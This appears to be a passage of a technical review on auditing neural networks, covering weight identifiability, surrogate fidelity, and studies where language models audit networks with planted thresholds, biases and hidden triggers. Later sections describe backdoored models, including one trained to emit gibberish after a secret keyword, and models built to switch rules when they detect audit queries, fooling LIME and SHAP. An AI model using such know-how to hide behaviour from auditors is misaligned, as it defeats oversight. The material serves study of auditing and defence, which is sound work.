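### An agreed baseline

Another approach assigns interactions to pairs of inputs from the start. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) uses a separate small network for each input and for each selected pair. The model then shows which inputs interact, and nobody has to decide which input in a pair is the effect modifier.

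Different weights can still give the same predictions, because the network for a pair of inputs can absorb each input's separate effect. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes the same problem in sums of trees. The usual solution is the functional ANOVA, which requires every effect to average to zero and to be uncorrelated with the effects of the inputs it contains. This leaves the pair with a pure interaction, which *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) defines as the variance that no smaller group of inputs can explain.

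To apply this to a table of a pair's effects, one subtracts the average of each row and column and adds it to the effect of the corresponding single input. One repeats this until the table stops changing. The result depends on the data. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) works through the product x₁x₂ for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, which comes to

x₁x₂ = −¼ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

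Only the last part is a pure interaction, and it accounts for one seventh of the product's variance. If both inputs had a mean of zero and were uncorrelated, the whole product would be a pure interaction. An auditor who purifies a network on one insurer's customers and a tree model on another's could therefore find different interactions even if the two models always give the same predictions.

Whether two inputs interact also depends on the scale of the output. For example, the logarithm of x₁x₂ is log x₁ + log x₂, which contains no interaction. The French models add up their terms on a logarithmic scale, so two inputs with separate effects on that scale multiply each other's effects on the expected number of claims. Interactions in two models are comparable only when both models use the same scale and the same reference data.

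*LiD-GLM* (Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the linear part of a model. The method adds a network to a linear model, which makes the linear coefficients ambiguous. One training run might give an input x a coefficient of 0.5, while another gives it 0.2 and has the network contribute the remaining 0.3x. After training, the method regresses the network's output on the inputs, adds the resulting linear part to the linear model and subtracts it from the network's output. The predictions stay the same, but both runs now have a coefficient of 0.5.

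They tested this on simulated data in which the true relationship was purely linear, using 1, 3 or 10 inputs and between 50 and 1,000 cases. When training started from random weights, the coefficients had substantial errors, and the correction generally reduced them. When training started from a fitted linear model, the errors were negligible even without the correction. This gives some support for using the tree model's starting values, at least when the true relationship is nearly linear.

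### Penalties on the weights

A penalty raises the training loss of some equally good solutions more than others. *Localized Lasso for High-Dimensional Regression* (2016) gives every case its own weights, which leaves far too many unknowns to determine from the data alone. It therefore adds one penalty for differences between the weights of related cases and another for using many inputs.

When different weights give the same predictions, the type of penalty determines which weights the fit produces. *Regularized Regression by Composition* (2026) shows this with health data on 1,200 people, using a model in which lead exposure can affect the probability of asthma in several overlapping ways. Without a penalty, the estimates were absurd, with an intercept of −312 and a coefficient of 587 for sex. The lasso, which penalises absolute values, concentrated the overlapping effect in one component.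 Ridge regression, which penalises squares, made the coefficients smaller but did not concentrate the effect in any one component.

For the weights a·x₅ and (½ − a)·x₄, a penalty on the average squared weight is smallest at a = ¼ if both inputs have the same variance, so it divides the term equally. A penalty on the average absolute weight is the same for every a from 0 to ½, so it doesn't favor any division. But if x₄ is larger than x₅ on average, this penalty puts the whole term on x₄, and changing the units of x₄ could reverse the choice. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's penalty on the difference between slopes and coefficients also divides the term equally here.

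Smoothness penalties can conflict with accuracy. Splittgerber and colleagues limit how quickly their network's output can change as the inputs change. On car fuel consumption data, they set the limit at 0.99 and the trained network reached only 0.52, so the limit had little effect on accuracy. When they predicted strokes in a data set of about 40,000 patients, the best predictions required a limit of around 14. At that level, the network can easily outweigh the linear coefficients. A limit strict enough to keep those coefficients meaningful made the predictions worse. In an audit, a smoothness penalty on the surrogate would also blur any sudden jump in the network's weights, such as one at a legal age limit.

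### Repeating the fit

Zakrisson and Lindholm did not run their recommended bootstrap on the French data. Splittgerber and colleagues ran a similar check on the car data. For each of five splits of the data, they took the 20 models that predicted best in their search over network sizes and other settings, and compared the linear coefficients. The coefficients varied widely before the correction described above and much less after it. Much of the variation had therefore come from how the models divided the score rather than from differences in their predictions.

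If the network's weight on vehicle age differs from the trees' by no more than it differs between two training runs of the network, an auditor can't attribute the difference to the type of model. The auditor should also check how much the predictions vary between runs. Stable predictions with unstable weights are a sign that the weights are not identifiable.

Weights can be stable across resamples even when other weights would give the same predictions. The tree model starts from a linear model in every resample, and with 610,000 policies that linear model would probably give more weight to the area code than to density nearly every time. The result would look reliable, although it partly reflects the starting point. Repeats should therefore vary the starting values, the order of coefficient updates and the step size, as well as the data.

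### Data in which correlated inputs come apart

None of these methods can tell two inputs apart if they always change together. The auditor needs cases in which only one of them changes.

An auditor who wants to know what the network does can make up such cases. Changing a policy's area code while keeping its density fixed shows whether the network uses the area code. Some of the resulting policies will be unlike any real one, so it is safer to change the inputs only slightly or to use combinations that occasionally occur.

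Finding out what the claims depend on requires real policies. Density almost fully determines the area code, but places with the same code can still differ in density. The most useful policies come from places with nearly the same density but different codes. If the area code matters apart from density, claim frequency should differ between these places. A model trained on all the policies gets most of its information from places where the two inputs agree, so it may never show which input the claims depend on.

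To account for stand-ins, Adler and colleagues alter the data so that the other inputs no longer predict the one being tested. Suppose an auditor wants to remove the driver's age from the bonus-malus level. The median beginner might have a level of 95 and the median experienced driver a level of 50. The method moves both to the midpoint, 72.5, and does the same at every other rank, which gives the two groups the same distribution. Drivers keep their rank within their group, which preserves some of the other information in the level. The auditor then runs the unchanged model on the altered data, and the loss of accuracy measures how much the model relied on age, directly or through stand-ins.

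This test works even if the model never receives the driver's age, and it doesn't need any weights. It measures information but doesn't show the route that information takes. Removing the area code also changes density, so the test can't show which of the two the network uses. Because the method alters one input at a time, Adler and colleagues cannot guarantee that it removes all of the information. A combination of vehicle power, region and bonus-malus level might still reveal a driver's age even if none of them does alone.

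## How often surrogate models recover planted relationships

A surrogate may contain patterns that the network doesn't, and it may miss others that the network does contain. To measure how often these errors happen, a researcher can plant a known relationship in a network and check whether an auditor's surrogate contains it. Liu and Yang published two such studies in November 2026. Their auditors were large language models, which wrote the surrogates as formulas.

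### A planted threshold and a planted interaction

In the first study in *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) simulated groups of 20,000 patients with a type of bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict death within a month. Each patient had ten clinical inputs, such as age and hypertension, and ten invented laboratory values between 0 and 10. The planted relationships involved only the laboratory values, so an auditor could not guess them from medical knowledge.

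The formula for the risk of death used log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. It contained at most one of these terms:

- a threshold, 0.9 × max(l₃ − 6, 0)
- an interaction, 1.6 × σ(l₅) × σ(l₈), where σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from almost 0 to almost 1 around the value 5

With the threshold, l₃ modifies its own weight, which is 0 when l₃ is 6 or less and 0.9 when l₃ is above 6. With the interaction, l₅ and l₈ modify each other's weights. Some simulations used the term at half strength, and others left it out, which produced null networks with no planted relationship to recover.

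The main auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It built each surrogate from linear terms, products of two inputs, and hinge terms, which are zero up to some value and then follow a straight line. In some runs, Astra had the stored weights as text and no tools. In others, it had the weights and a tool for running calculations. In the rest, it had the same tool and access to the network's predictions but not its weights.

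Liu and Yang scored each surrogate on the planted relationship. For the threshold, they took the change in log-odds as l₃ rises from 5 to 9 and subtracted the change as it rises from 1 to 5. The planted formula gives 2.7, and any straight line gives zero. For the interaction, they took the change in log-odds as l₅ rises from 2 to 8 when l₈ is 8 and subtracted the change when l₈ is 2. The planted formula gives 1.58. They counted the relationship as recovered if the surrogate's value had the same sign as the network's and was at least half its size. On a null network, they counted a value of 0.5 or more as a false alarm.

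| Stored weights | Astra's access | Threshold recovered | Interaction recovered | Surrogate's strength ÷ network's | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | weights, no tools | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.56 to 1.07 | 0.41 to 0.89 |
| 1,217 | weights, no tools | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.44 to 1.69 | 0.33 to 0.92 |
| 3,457 | weights, no tools | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.00 to 2.39 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| 3,457 | weights and calculations | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.97 to 1.03 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
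| 3,457 | predictions and calculations | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.02 to 1.10 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| 38,401 | weights and calculations | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.98 to 1.08 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| 38,401 | predictions and calculations | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.97 to 1.04 | 0.96 to 0.98 |

Without tools, Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on the smallest of these networks but became unreliable as the networks grew. When it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, including some on network sizes not in the table. With calculations, it also raised no false alarms in 21 runs on null networks, though that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. Three other GPT-6 models did about as well when they could run calculations.

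The size of the network therefore hindered only an auditor that had to do the arithmetic without a tool. Liu and Yang also trained networks of 105 weights. In two of these networks, they reordered the hidden units and reversed the signs of half the units without changing the predictions. Astra recovered the same relationships at nearly the same strength, so it was not relying on how the weights were arranged.

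### One slope used for the whole function

In the failed runs, Astra had planned to calculate the network's output over a range of inputs but could not without a tool. Instead, it calculated the slopes at a single midpoint (a patient aged 60, with every laboratory value at 5 and every yes-or-no input at 0.5) and used them as a linear model for all patients. The slopes were correct, but they described the network only near that midpoint.

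The planted formulas show how large the resulting error can be. At the midpoint, l₃ is below its threshold, so its slope is zero and the linear model misses the threshold. A trained network smooths the corner at the threshold, so its slope at the midpoint may differ slightly from zero. In the interaction, the slope for l₅ at the midpoint is 0.4, so the linear model adds 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 to the log-odds when l₅ rises from 2 to 8, whatever the value of l₈.

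| l₈ | Increase in the planted formula | Increase in the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| 8 | 1.59 | 2.40 |

The linear model overstates the effect in every row and contains no interaction. Adding a product term does not help if its coefficient also comes from the midpoint. Both S-curves are steepest there, so the locally correct coefficient of 0.4 would make the interaction 0.4 × 6 × 6 = 14.4 instead of 1.58.

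The same shortcut also made the linear surrogates show effects that did not exist. Liu and Yang checked 65 places where the risk formula contained no effect, and the surrogates showed one at up to seven of them. An auditor can catch this error by comparing the surrogate with the network at many points across each input's range.

### Access to weights or to predictions

Once Astra could calculate, seeing the weights gave it no measurable advantage. This makes sense because everything Liu and Yang scored depends only on the predictions. An auditor can estimate local weights from predictions by raising each input slightly in turn and dividing the change in the output by the change in the input. With 20 inputs, this takes 21 queries per patient.

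Liu and Yang found the same in a different task. They trained a network on records that understated the deaths of women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. This lowered the network's log-odds for the group by 1.6. Using calculations, Astra found the group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. Astra raised one false alarm in six runs on a network trained on correct records.

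They also tried two scripts that used no language model. Each fitted an additive model to the network's predictions and searched the remaining error for subgroups. One tried every combination of up to three yes-or-no conditions with an optional age limit, and found the group, women farmers over 70. The other fitted a decision tree with three levels and missed it. As in the four-region network, a greedy tree gains almost nothing from its first split, because the additive model already accounts for each input's average effect.

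The equal results for weights and predictions probably depend on having plenty of queries. Liu and Yang point to a separate audit of radiotherapy networks in which an auditor with few queries and no calculator did worse than one that read the weights. Weights could also help with behaviour so rare that ordinary queries miss it, but reading them without calculations may not be enough. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of them trained to produce gibberish after a secret keyword. When the poisoned examples appeared throughout training, Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs. It never found the keyword or described its effect.

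### A blinded test on stroke patients

In their other study, Liu and Yang used real records from the International Stroke Trial. They trained four kinds of model for each of two outcomes, made three copies of each model, and planted one flaw in each copy. Astra audited the 8 clean and 24 flawed models three times each, using only queries and calculations. Its instructions did not say that any model had a planted flaw, but they named the three kinds of problem to look for: an underestimated subgroup, a risk factor with the wrong direction, and a sudden step in risk.

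An analyst also fitted a mostly additive surrogate to each model for comparison. The table gives averages for each kind of model.

| Audited model | R², Astra's surrogate | R², analyst's surrogate | Average error in log-odds, Astra's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 |
| Explainable boosting machine (a sum of step functions) | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 |
| Boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 |
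| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 |

The surrogates were least faithful for neural networks, although Liu and Yang had expected the tree models to be harder. An error of 0.269 would turn a predicted risk of 20% into about 25%. Giving Astra the weights of the two clean networks raised R² only from 0.947 to 0.951. The surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with the analyst's 42, so a clinician could test one but would struggle to read it.

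Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so it found the flaw in 23 of the 24 models. A script found the flaw in all 24, but the people who wrote it knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of risk factors with their correct directions.

Astra also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of these described something real but too small to pass, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that the program could not find in the model. When Astra found the planted flaw, it nearly always listed that flaw first. But it listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those runs the program could not find the first problem listed. An auditor should therefore check each reported problem with further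 queries, including the first one listed.

Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, but only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

### Fidelity on the feature in question

Astra missed only one flaw, in a logistic regression, the kind of model for which its surrogates had the highest R². Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, a difficulty perceiving space, which changed the log-odds by 0.58 for 18% of patients. The surrogate may have contained the reversed effect without Astra recognising it as a problem, but a high R² is not enough to establish that the surrogate contained it.

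Leaving out a relationship lowers R² by at most the relationship's share of the total variance. The reversal has a variance of 0.18 × 0.82 × 0.58² ≈ 0.05. If the model's log-odds had a variance of 2.25, for example, a surrogate could get the direction of this effect wrong and still have an R² of 0.98. The part of the planted interaction between l₅ and l₈ that no additive model can capture has a variance of about 0.10, so a surrogate without any interaction could still reach an R² of 0.95.

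A surrogate with low overall fidelity can still capture the feature that matters. In one run on a 353-weight network, Astra's surrogate had an R² of only 0.41 but reproduced the threshold at about 90% of its strength.

Researchers often use overall fidelity to decide whether a surrogate is worth interpreting. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) does this for a model that grades student writing, with surrogate R² values from 0.81 to 0.95. This is a reasonable first test, but the 5% to 19% of variance left unexplained could include a relationship as large as the planted interaction.

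In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately used rule-based surrogates to mislead people about a model. They built a bail model that used race and gender, then fitted surrogates to it. One surrogate used neither input but still agreed with the model on 98.2% of defendants, because other inputs can stand in for race and gender. The researchers showed each of 41 law students either the model or a surrogate. Of those who saw the model, 9% would have trusted the model enough to use it, compared with 88% of those who saw this surrogate. Each group had only about ten students, but the difference is very large.

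Readers can also miss an input the model relies on because it appears deep in the surrogate tree. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, proved that a company that chooses the tree's data can push the split on group membership below any fixed level, even if the model rejects every member of the group.

An auditor should therefore measure fidelity separately for each input that matters. To test fidelity on race, the auditor can change only the race in a record and compare how much the model's output and the surrogate's output change. For a coefficient function, the auditor can compute the R² between the model's local weights and the surrogate's, and for a subgroup, the surrogate's average error among its members.

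### Null networks and repeated runs

Null networks show what an auditor reports when there is nothing to find. With calculations, Astra never reported an effect as large as the planted ones in Liu and Yang's null networks, but it did list three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run. These relationships were present in the networks, which had fitted some noise, and they changed the log-odds by about 0.3 to 0.5 over the full range of a laboratory value. An effect of that size in another network of this type would be weak evidence of a relationship in the data.

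Another option is to give the auditor a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs, reviews many interpretability methods that produce plausible explanations even for random networks. It recommends running the whole analysis on randomised networks as well as the real one. If the real network gives a stronger result than each of 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

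Testing on a random network shows whether the method invents patterns, while testing on a network trained on data without the relationship shows whether training creates them. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found an invented pattern after shuffling the weights of an image classifier. The language model Claude Opus 5.5, working without tools, still named the image dataset CIFAR-10 as the training data, with 45% confidence. The answer happened to be correct for the original network, but the shuffled weights could not have supported it.

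Repeating an audit shows how much the result depends on chance in the auditor's work. Without tools, three of Astra's runs on the same 3,457-weight network estimated the interaction's strength at anywhere from zero to more than twice its true value. With calculations, repeated runs nearly agreed. But repeating an audit can't reveal an error the auditor makes every time, such as Astra missing the reversed risk factor in all three runs.

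Retraining the network on resampled data can also fail to expose a false interaction. Liu and Yang trained three networks on resamples of one simulated group of patients with the planted threshold. All three networks contained a negative interaction between l₃ and l₁₀, with strengths of −0.55, −0.57 and −0.85, although the risk formula had no such term. With real data, an auditor could check for false interactions by simulating outcomes from a model without the suspected interaction and training new networks on them. If the interaction still appears, it is probably a product of training.

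### Inputs outside the usual range

*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) points out that a decision tree with enough branches can match any classifier exactly on any given data set. Perfect fidelity on the data used to build a tree is therefore no evidence that the tree matches the classifier on other cases, so the auditor has to hold some data back for testing.

Testing a surrogate on held-out cases from the same source can also miss problems outside the training range. Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian housing data from the middle 80% of incomes and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 within this range but fell to 0.29 in the lowest tenth of incomes. In the highest tenth, fidelity was still about 0.65, but the surrogate predicted the real outcomes better than the network did.

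A surrogate can match a network almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still often differ from it on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to match opening and closing brackets and then simplified part of their internal calculations. One simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, it often differed from the original, which was still almost always right. Another simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets. A surrogate can therefore make a network look worse or better at handling new cases than it is.

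*Position* (2026) recommends testing an explanation on data where the supposed mechanism still applies but the shortcuts that could imitate it do not. In the French insurance data, one such test could be to predict the network's scores for policies from places where area code and population density don't match as they usually do.

It is less clear what to do with inputs that could never occur. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) warns that models trained on the same data, with similar accuracy, disagree about such inputs, which makes any one model's behavior on them hard to interpret. Goworek and colleagues had language models translate game-playing networks into code. The code for one network matched it even on impossible boards. Another network could be translated exactly into rules only for boards that can occur in a game, but this limit is harmless because a player needs no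 others.

It therefore seems best to report fidelity separately for ordinary cases, rare but possible cases, and impossible ones. An insurer may have to price a policy for a rare case, such as a 19-year-old with a powerful old car. A mismatch between the surrogate and the network matters much less for an impossible case, such as an 18-year-old with decades of accident-free driving. For surrogates that describe one neighbourhood at a time, Yao and colleagues also recommend reporting coverage, the share of test cases where the local fit is acceptable.

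### Models built to deceive an auditor

Impossible inputs matter more if the developer wants to hide something. Like LIME, the popular method SHAP explains a single prediction by altering the record, and many of the altered records look unlike any real person. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a detector to recognise these records. Their model decided real cases entirely by race or gender but switched to a harmless rule whenever the detector identified an altered record. On data about criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants, the explanations mostly pointed to the harmless inputs. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool than LIME.

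Later defences mostly try to make the altered records more realistic or to detect the switch. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) compare the model's answer for each record with its answers for the most similar realistic records. If many answers for altered records don't fit the answers for their neighbours, the developer may be hiding something. This exposed the concealed inputs in their tests, but the auditor needs a good sample of realistic records that the developer did not choose. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists several other defences, including better generators of artificial records, and *SHLIME* (2025) continues work on the problem.

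A surrogate fitted to random queries would have the same weakness as LIME, because it would learn the harmless rule. An auditor can reduce the risk by using real records, changing them only slightly, and comparing real people who differ in race but are otherwise similar.

None of the models in Liu and Yang's studies was designed to detect audits, so their finding that querying a model works as well as inspecting its weights may not apply to a dishonest developer. An auditor with the model's files could look for an audit detector directly, but this would be harder if the developer had trained a single network to imitate the detector, the rule used during audits and the rule used otherwise.

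## Checking stored weights against written rules

Sometimes the rules exist before the network does. For example, a hospital may have a written protocol that a network should follow, and an auditor may want to check the network's file against it before anyone relies on the network. The file contains stored weights and biases, not local weights. The first layer's stored weights are the easiest to relate to a rule because each one applies to a named input.

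### The norm of the weights leaving an input

The simplest statistic is an input's first-layer norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared stored weights from that input to the first hidden layer. If a rule depends on an input whose norm is close to zero, the network probably doesn't apply the rule.

Ranking inputs by the norm of their stored weights depends on the units of measurement, as the average size of a local weight does. In the invented insurance network, vehicle age has a stored weight of 1 into each of the two hidden units, so its norm is √2 ≈ 1.41. The driver's age has weights of 0 and −1, so its norm is 1 and it ranks below vehicle age. If vehicle age were measured in months, its norm would be only about 0.12, and the norm of the driver's age would be more than eight times as large.

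*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be in a network that drives a simulated car up a hill. The stored weights on the car's velocity were as large as 17, compared with at most 0.8 for the other inputs. But the velocity only ranges from −0.07 to 0.07, so it never adds more than about 17 × 0.07 ≈ 1.2 to the sum in a hidden unit.

Multiplying each norm by the standard deviation of its input removes the dependence on units. If vehicle age has a standard deviation of five years, the result is about 7.1 whether age is measured in years (1.41 × 5) or months (0.118 × 60). Many developers scale the inputs before training, which has a similar effect, but an auditor should check how they did it.

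### Rescaling and reordering hidden units

Scaling the inputs does not fully solve the problem, because hidden units have no natural scale either. For any positive number c, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves every prediction unchanged. The table shows three ways to write the second unit of the insurance network.

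| Second unit | Norm, vehicle age | Norm, driver's age | Score, 20-year-old with eight-year-old car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × ReLU(vehicle age − driver's age + 25) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 44 |
| 0.02 × ReLU(100 × vehicle age − 100 × driver's age + 2,500) | 100.00 | 100.00 | 44 |
| 200 × ReLU(0.01 × vehicle age − 0.01 × driver's age + 0.25) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 44 |

In the last row, the norm for the driver's age is a hundredth of the norm for vehicle age, even though the driver's age matters exactly as much as before.

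Rescaling a unit doesn't change the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. For the driver's age, the product is −2 whether the weights are −1 and 2, −100 and 0.02, or −0.01 and 200. Local weights are sums of such products, so rescaling doesn't change them either. An auditor who suspects from a small norm that the network ignores an input can check by calculating the input's local weights.

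Ordinary training rarely produces units as lopsided as the one in the last row. Training starts with stored weights of similar size, and developers often penalise large weights, so the penalty for an outgoing weight of 200 would be very large. The norm is therefore more reliable for a network straight from training than for one that somebody has edited.

Reordering the hidden units, by contrast, doesn't change the norm, because a sum of squares doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

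### Four rules for radiotherapy requests

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested whether a language model could compare stored weights with a protocol. Their networks screen requests for radiotherapy of the head and neck. A request states how much radiation the tumour region should get and how much the nearby organs may get, measured in gray (Gy). The network either passes it on to automated planning or escalates it to a physicist. The protocol requires escalation if at least one of four rules applies:

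- The cap rule applies if the dose that the target must receive is higher than the maximum dose allowed anywhere in it.
- The mandible rule applies if the plan would have to give part of the jawbone more than its limit.
- The cord rule applies if the limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.
- The missing-structure rule applies if the request names a structure that nobody has outlined on the scan.

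The mandible rule is the most complicated. At most 5% of the target may receive less than the required dose. If a 150 cc target contains 15.3 cc of mandible, only 7.5 cc of the bone can receive less than the required dose, and the other 7.8 cc must receive all of it. If the required dose is 66.5 Gy and the limit for the mandible is 53.1 Gy, no plan can satisfy the request.

Each network had eight inputs and two hidden layers of ReLU units. A network with 16 units per layer had 433 stored weights and biases, and the largest networks had 4,801. Nusrat and Nusrat planted one flaw in each of 18 small networks by changing the training data.

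In 12 of these networks, the flaw was a confound that hid one of the rules. For example, every training request that broke the mandible rule also broke the cap rule, so a network could get all the training requests right without learning the mandible rule. Testing such a network on requests similar to the training ones would not reveal the problem. In a pilot, four networks with this confound missed all the test requests that broke only the mandible rule, but were right about every other kind of request in the test set.

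Three more networks learned an outdated cord rule, which escalated a request only if the limit was more than 3 Gy too low. The last three learned a hidden trigger. They were trained to send requests with a missing structure to automated planning if the target's volume was between 212 and 216 cc.

The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which had the protocol and the weights but no data, calculator or way to run code. It had to decide whether the network followed the protocol, describe any exceptions as conditions on the inputs, and propose the smallest edit that would correct them. Nusrat and Nusrat tested its claims and edits on about 420,000 simulated requests.

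### Flaws found in the stored weights

The table compares Claude's results with two simple statistics and with a version of the audit in which Claude had no access to the weights but could test the network on up to 150 requests of its choice.

| Flaw | Claude, from the weights | Smallest norm | Switch-on point | Claude, from 150 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule hidden | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | not designed for this | 4 of 4 |
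| Cord threshold shifted | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Claude named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 flawed networks, and guessing from the protocol does not explain this result. When Nusrat and Nusrat gave it the protocol without any weights, it picked the mandible rule as the most likely failure all three times and expected the network to escalate too many requests instead of too few. With the weights, it named the broken rule in all nine networks where that rule was one of the other three.

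The first statistic averages the first-layer norms of the inputs specific to each rule, such as the two cord inputs for the cord rule, and picks the rule with the smallest average. It found the hidden rule in all 12 networks, in the pilot networks and in four larger ones. A network that doesn't need an input to get the training cases right tends to end up with small stored weights on it. Conditions were favourable, because all the networks had similar training and the inputs were already on comparable scales. The statistic also picks a rule even when the network has no flaw, so an auditor would need norms from networks without flaws to judge whether the smallest average is low enough to indicate one.

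The norms missed the shifted threshold because the network still uses both cord inputs. What changes is the bias. Consider a hidden unit with a stored weight of w on the lowest achievable cord dose, −w on the cord limit, and a bias of b. The networks receive each dose as (Gy − 50)/10, so the sum in this unit is

w × (lowest achievable dose − limit)/10 + b

and the unit switches on when the limit is −10b/w Gy too low. With w = 2 and b = −0.52, that is 2.6 Gy. The earliest such unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 Gy in the three networks with the shift, and at 0.03 Gy or less in every other network that had one. Unlike the norm, this statistic doesn't change when someone rescales the unit, because c multiplies both b and w.

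Nusrat and Nusrat chose both statistics after they knew which flaws they had planted, but Claude didn't know what kind of flaw to look for. According to its answers, it worked out which inputs each unit used, calculated switch-on points, and checked its conclusions by computing the network's output by hand for selected requests. It had an advantage over the statistics because it could choose a suitable check for each network. However, each hidden rule and shifted threshold it found could be detected from a single unit, so the study doesn't show that Claude could find a flaw spread over many units.

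The trigger is probably a flaw of that kind. The sum in one first-layer unit can only rise or fall steadily with the target's volume, so a network needs several units to react only to volumes between 212 and 216 cc. The volume and the missing-structure flag also matter for other rules, so their norms look normal. Nusrat and Nusrat add that people can build triggers that no efficient inspection of the weights would reveal, so an inspection that finds nothing can't rule out a trigger.

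### Healthy networks and missed flaws

Claude had more trouble with networks that followed the protocol. Nusrat and Nusrat audited five of them, some more than once. Claude cleared two without being told to stop and answer, one in 16 minutes and the other in 38. It cleared a third only after it ran out of time, and called its answer tentative. In the fourth, it reported a flaw that did not exist, and its proposed edit would have made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. A safety filter interrupted five of the eight audits of these networks, which probably made the results worse.

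An auditor that finds 16 of 18 flaws but clears only two of five healthy networks is of limited use to a hospital, which mostly needs to know whether it can start using a network. Across all the audits, including those with test requests and other language models, four of the 49 claims were false, and all four reported a flaw in the mandible rule. Claude had suspected the same rule when it had no weights to read, so an auditor should be especially sceptical of a reported flaw in the most complicated rule.

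Claude also missed a flaw that nobody had planted. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, the four pilot networks still sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. Claude did correctly report that these networks ignored the mandible rule, so one correct finding is not evidence that the audit is complete.

Testing these networks was faster and more reliable than reading their weights. With 150 requests, Claude needed two to three minutes per network. Since the four rules are precise enough to write as code, Nusrat and Nusrat could also compare every network's decisions with the protocol directly. The networks with hidden rules or shifted thresholds made at least 10,523 errors in about 400,000 requests, those with triggers made 354 to 473 even outside the trigger's range, and the healthy ones made at most three. This check took 0.4 seconds for all 21 networks.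 A formal verifier could prove that such a small network follows the protocol everywhere, or produce a request on which it does not. Nusrat and Nusrat did not test one, but they expect it to do better than a language model on networks of this size.

Reading the weights is more useful for repairs. Claude corrected all 16 flaws it had found, and 14 of the edits broke no correct decision. The median edit changed three numbers. To correct the cord threshold, Claude changed only the biases of one to three units. Ordinary retraining also repaired the networks within seconds, but it changed nearly every weight, which makes it harder for a physicist to see what is different.

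Some edits produced stored weights as large as 20 million. These networks worked in the tests, but several failed when Nusrat and Nusrat ran them in 16-bit arithmetic, a faster format that cannot hold numbers above about 65,000. In most of these cases the score became undefined, and the network sent every request to automated planning, including the ones it should have escalated. Two mathematically equivalent networks can therefore behave differently when run. Weights this large also make the first-layer norm useless, because one huge weight outweighs all the others from the same input.

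### Reading game networks without any rules

In the radiotherapy study, the protocol specified what Claude should look for. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of networks trained to play simple video games and asked which game each network played. Astra had no tools and no list of possible games. It correctly named all four games: Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway.

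The network receives the 10-by-10 game board through five input channels, which show the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Each of the resulting 500 inputs connects to 32 hidden units, so the first layer has 16,000 weights, out of 17,253 weights and biases in the whole network. The question to Astra included the channel names. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) points out that these names and the positions on the board reveal a lot.

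In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) calculated the norm of the first-layer weights for every cell in three lines of code and plotted the results as heat maps. In the agent's channel for Breakout, the large norms form a row along the bottom of the board, where the paddle moves. In Pac-Man, the maze is visible. Goedecke thinks most people could name at least three of the games from these pictures.

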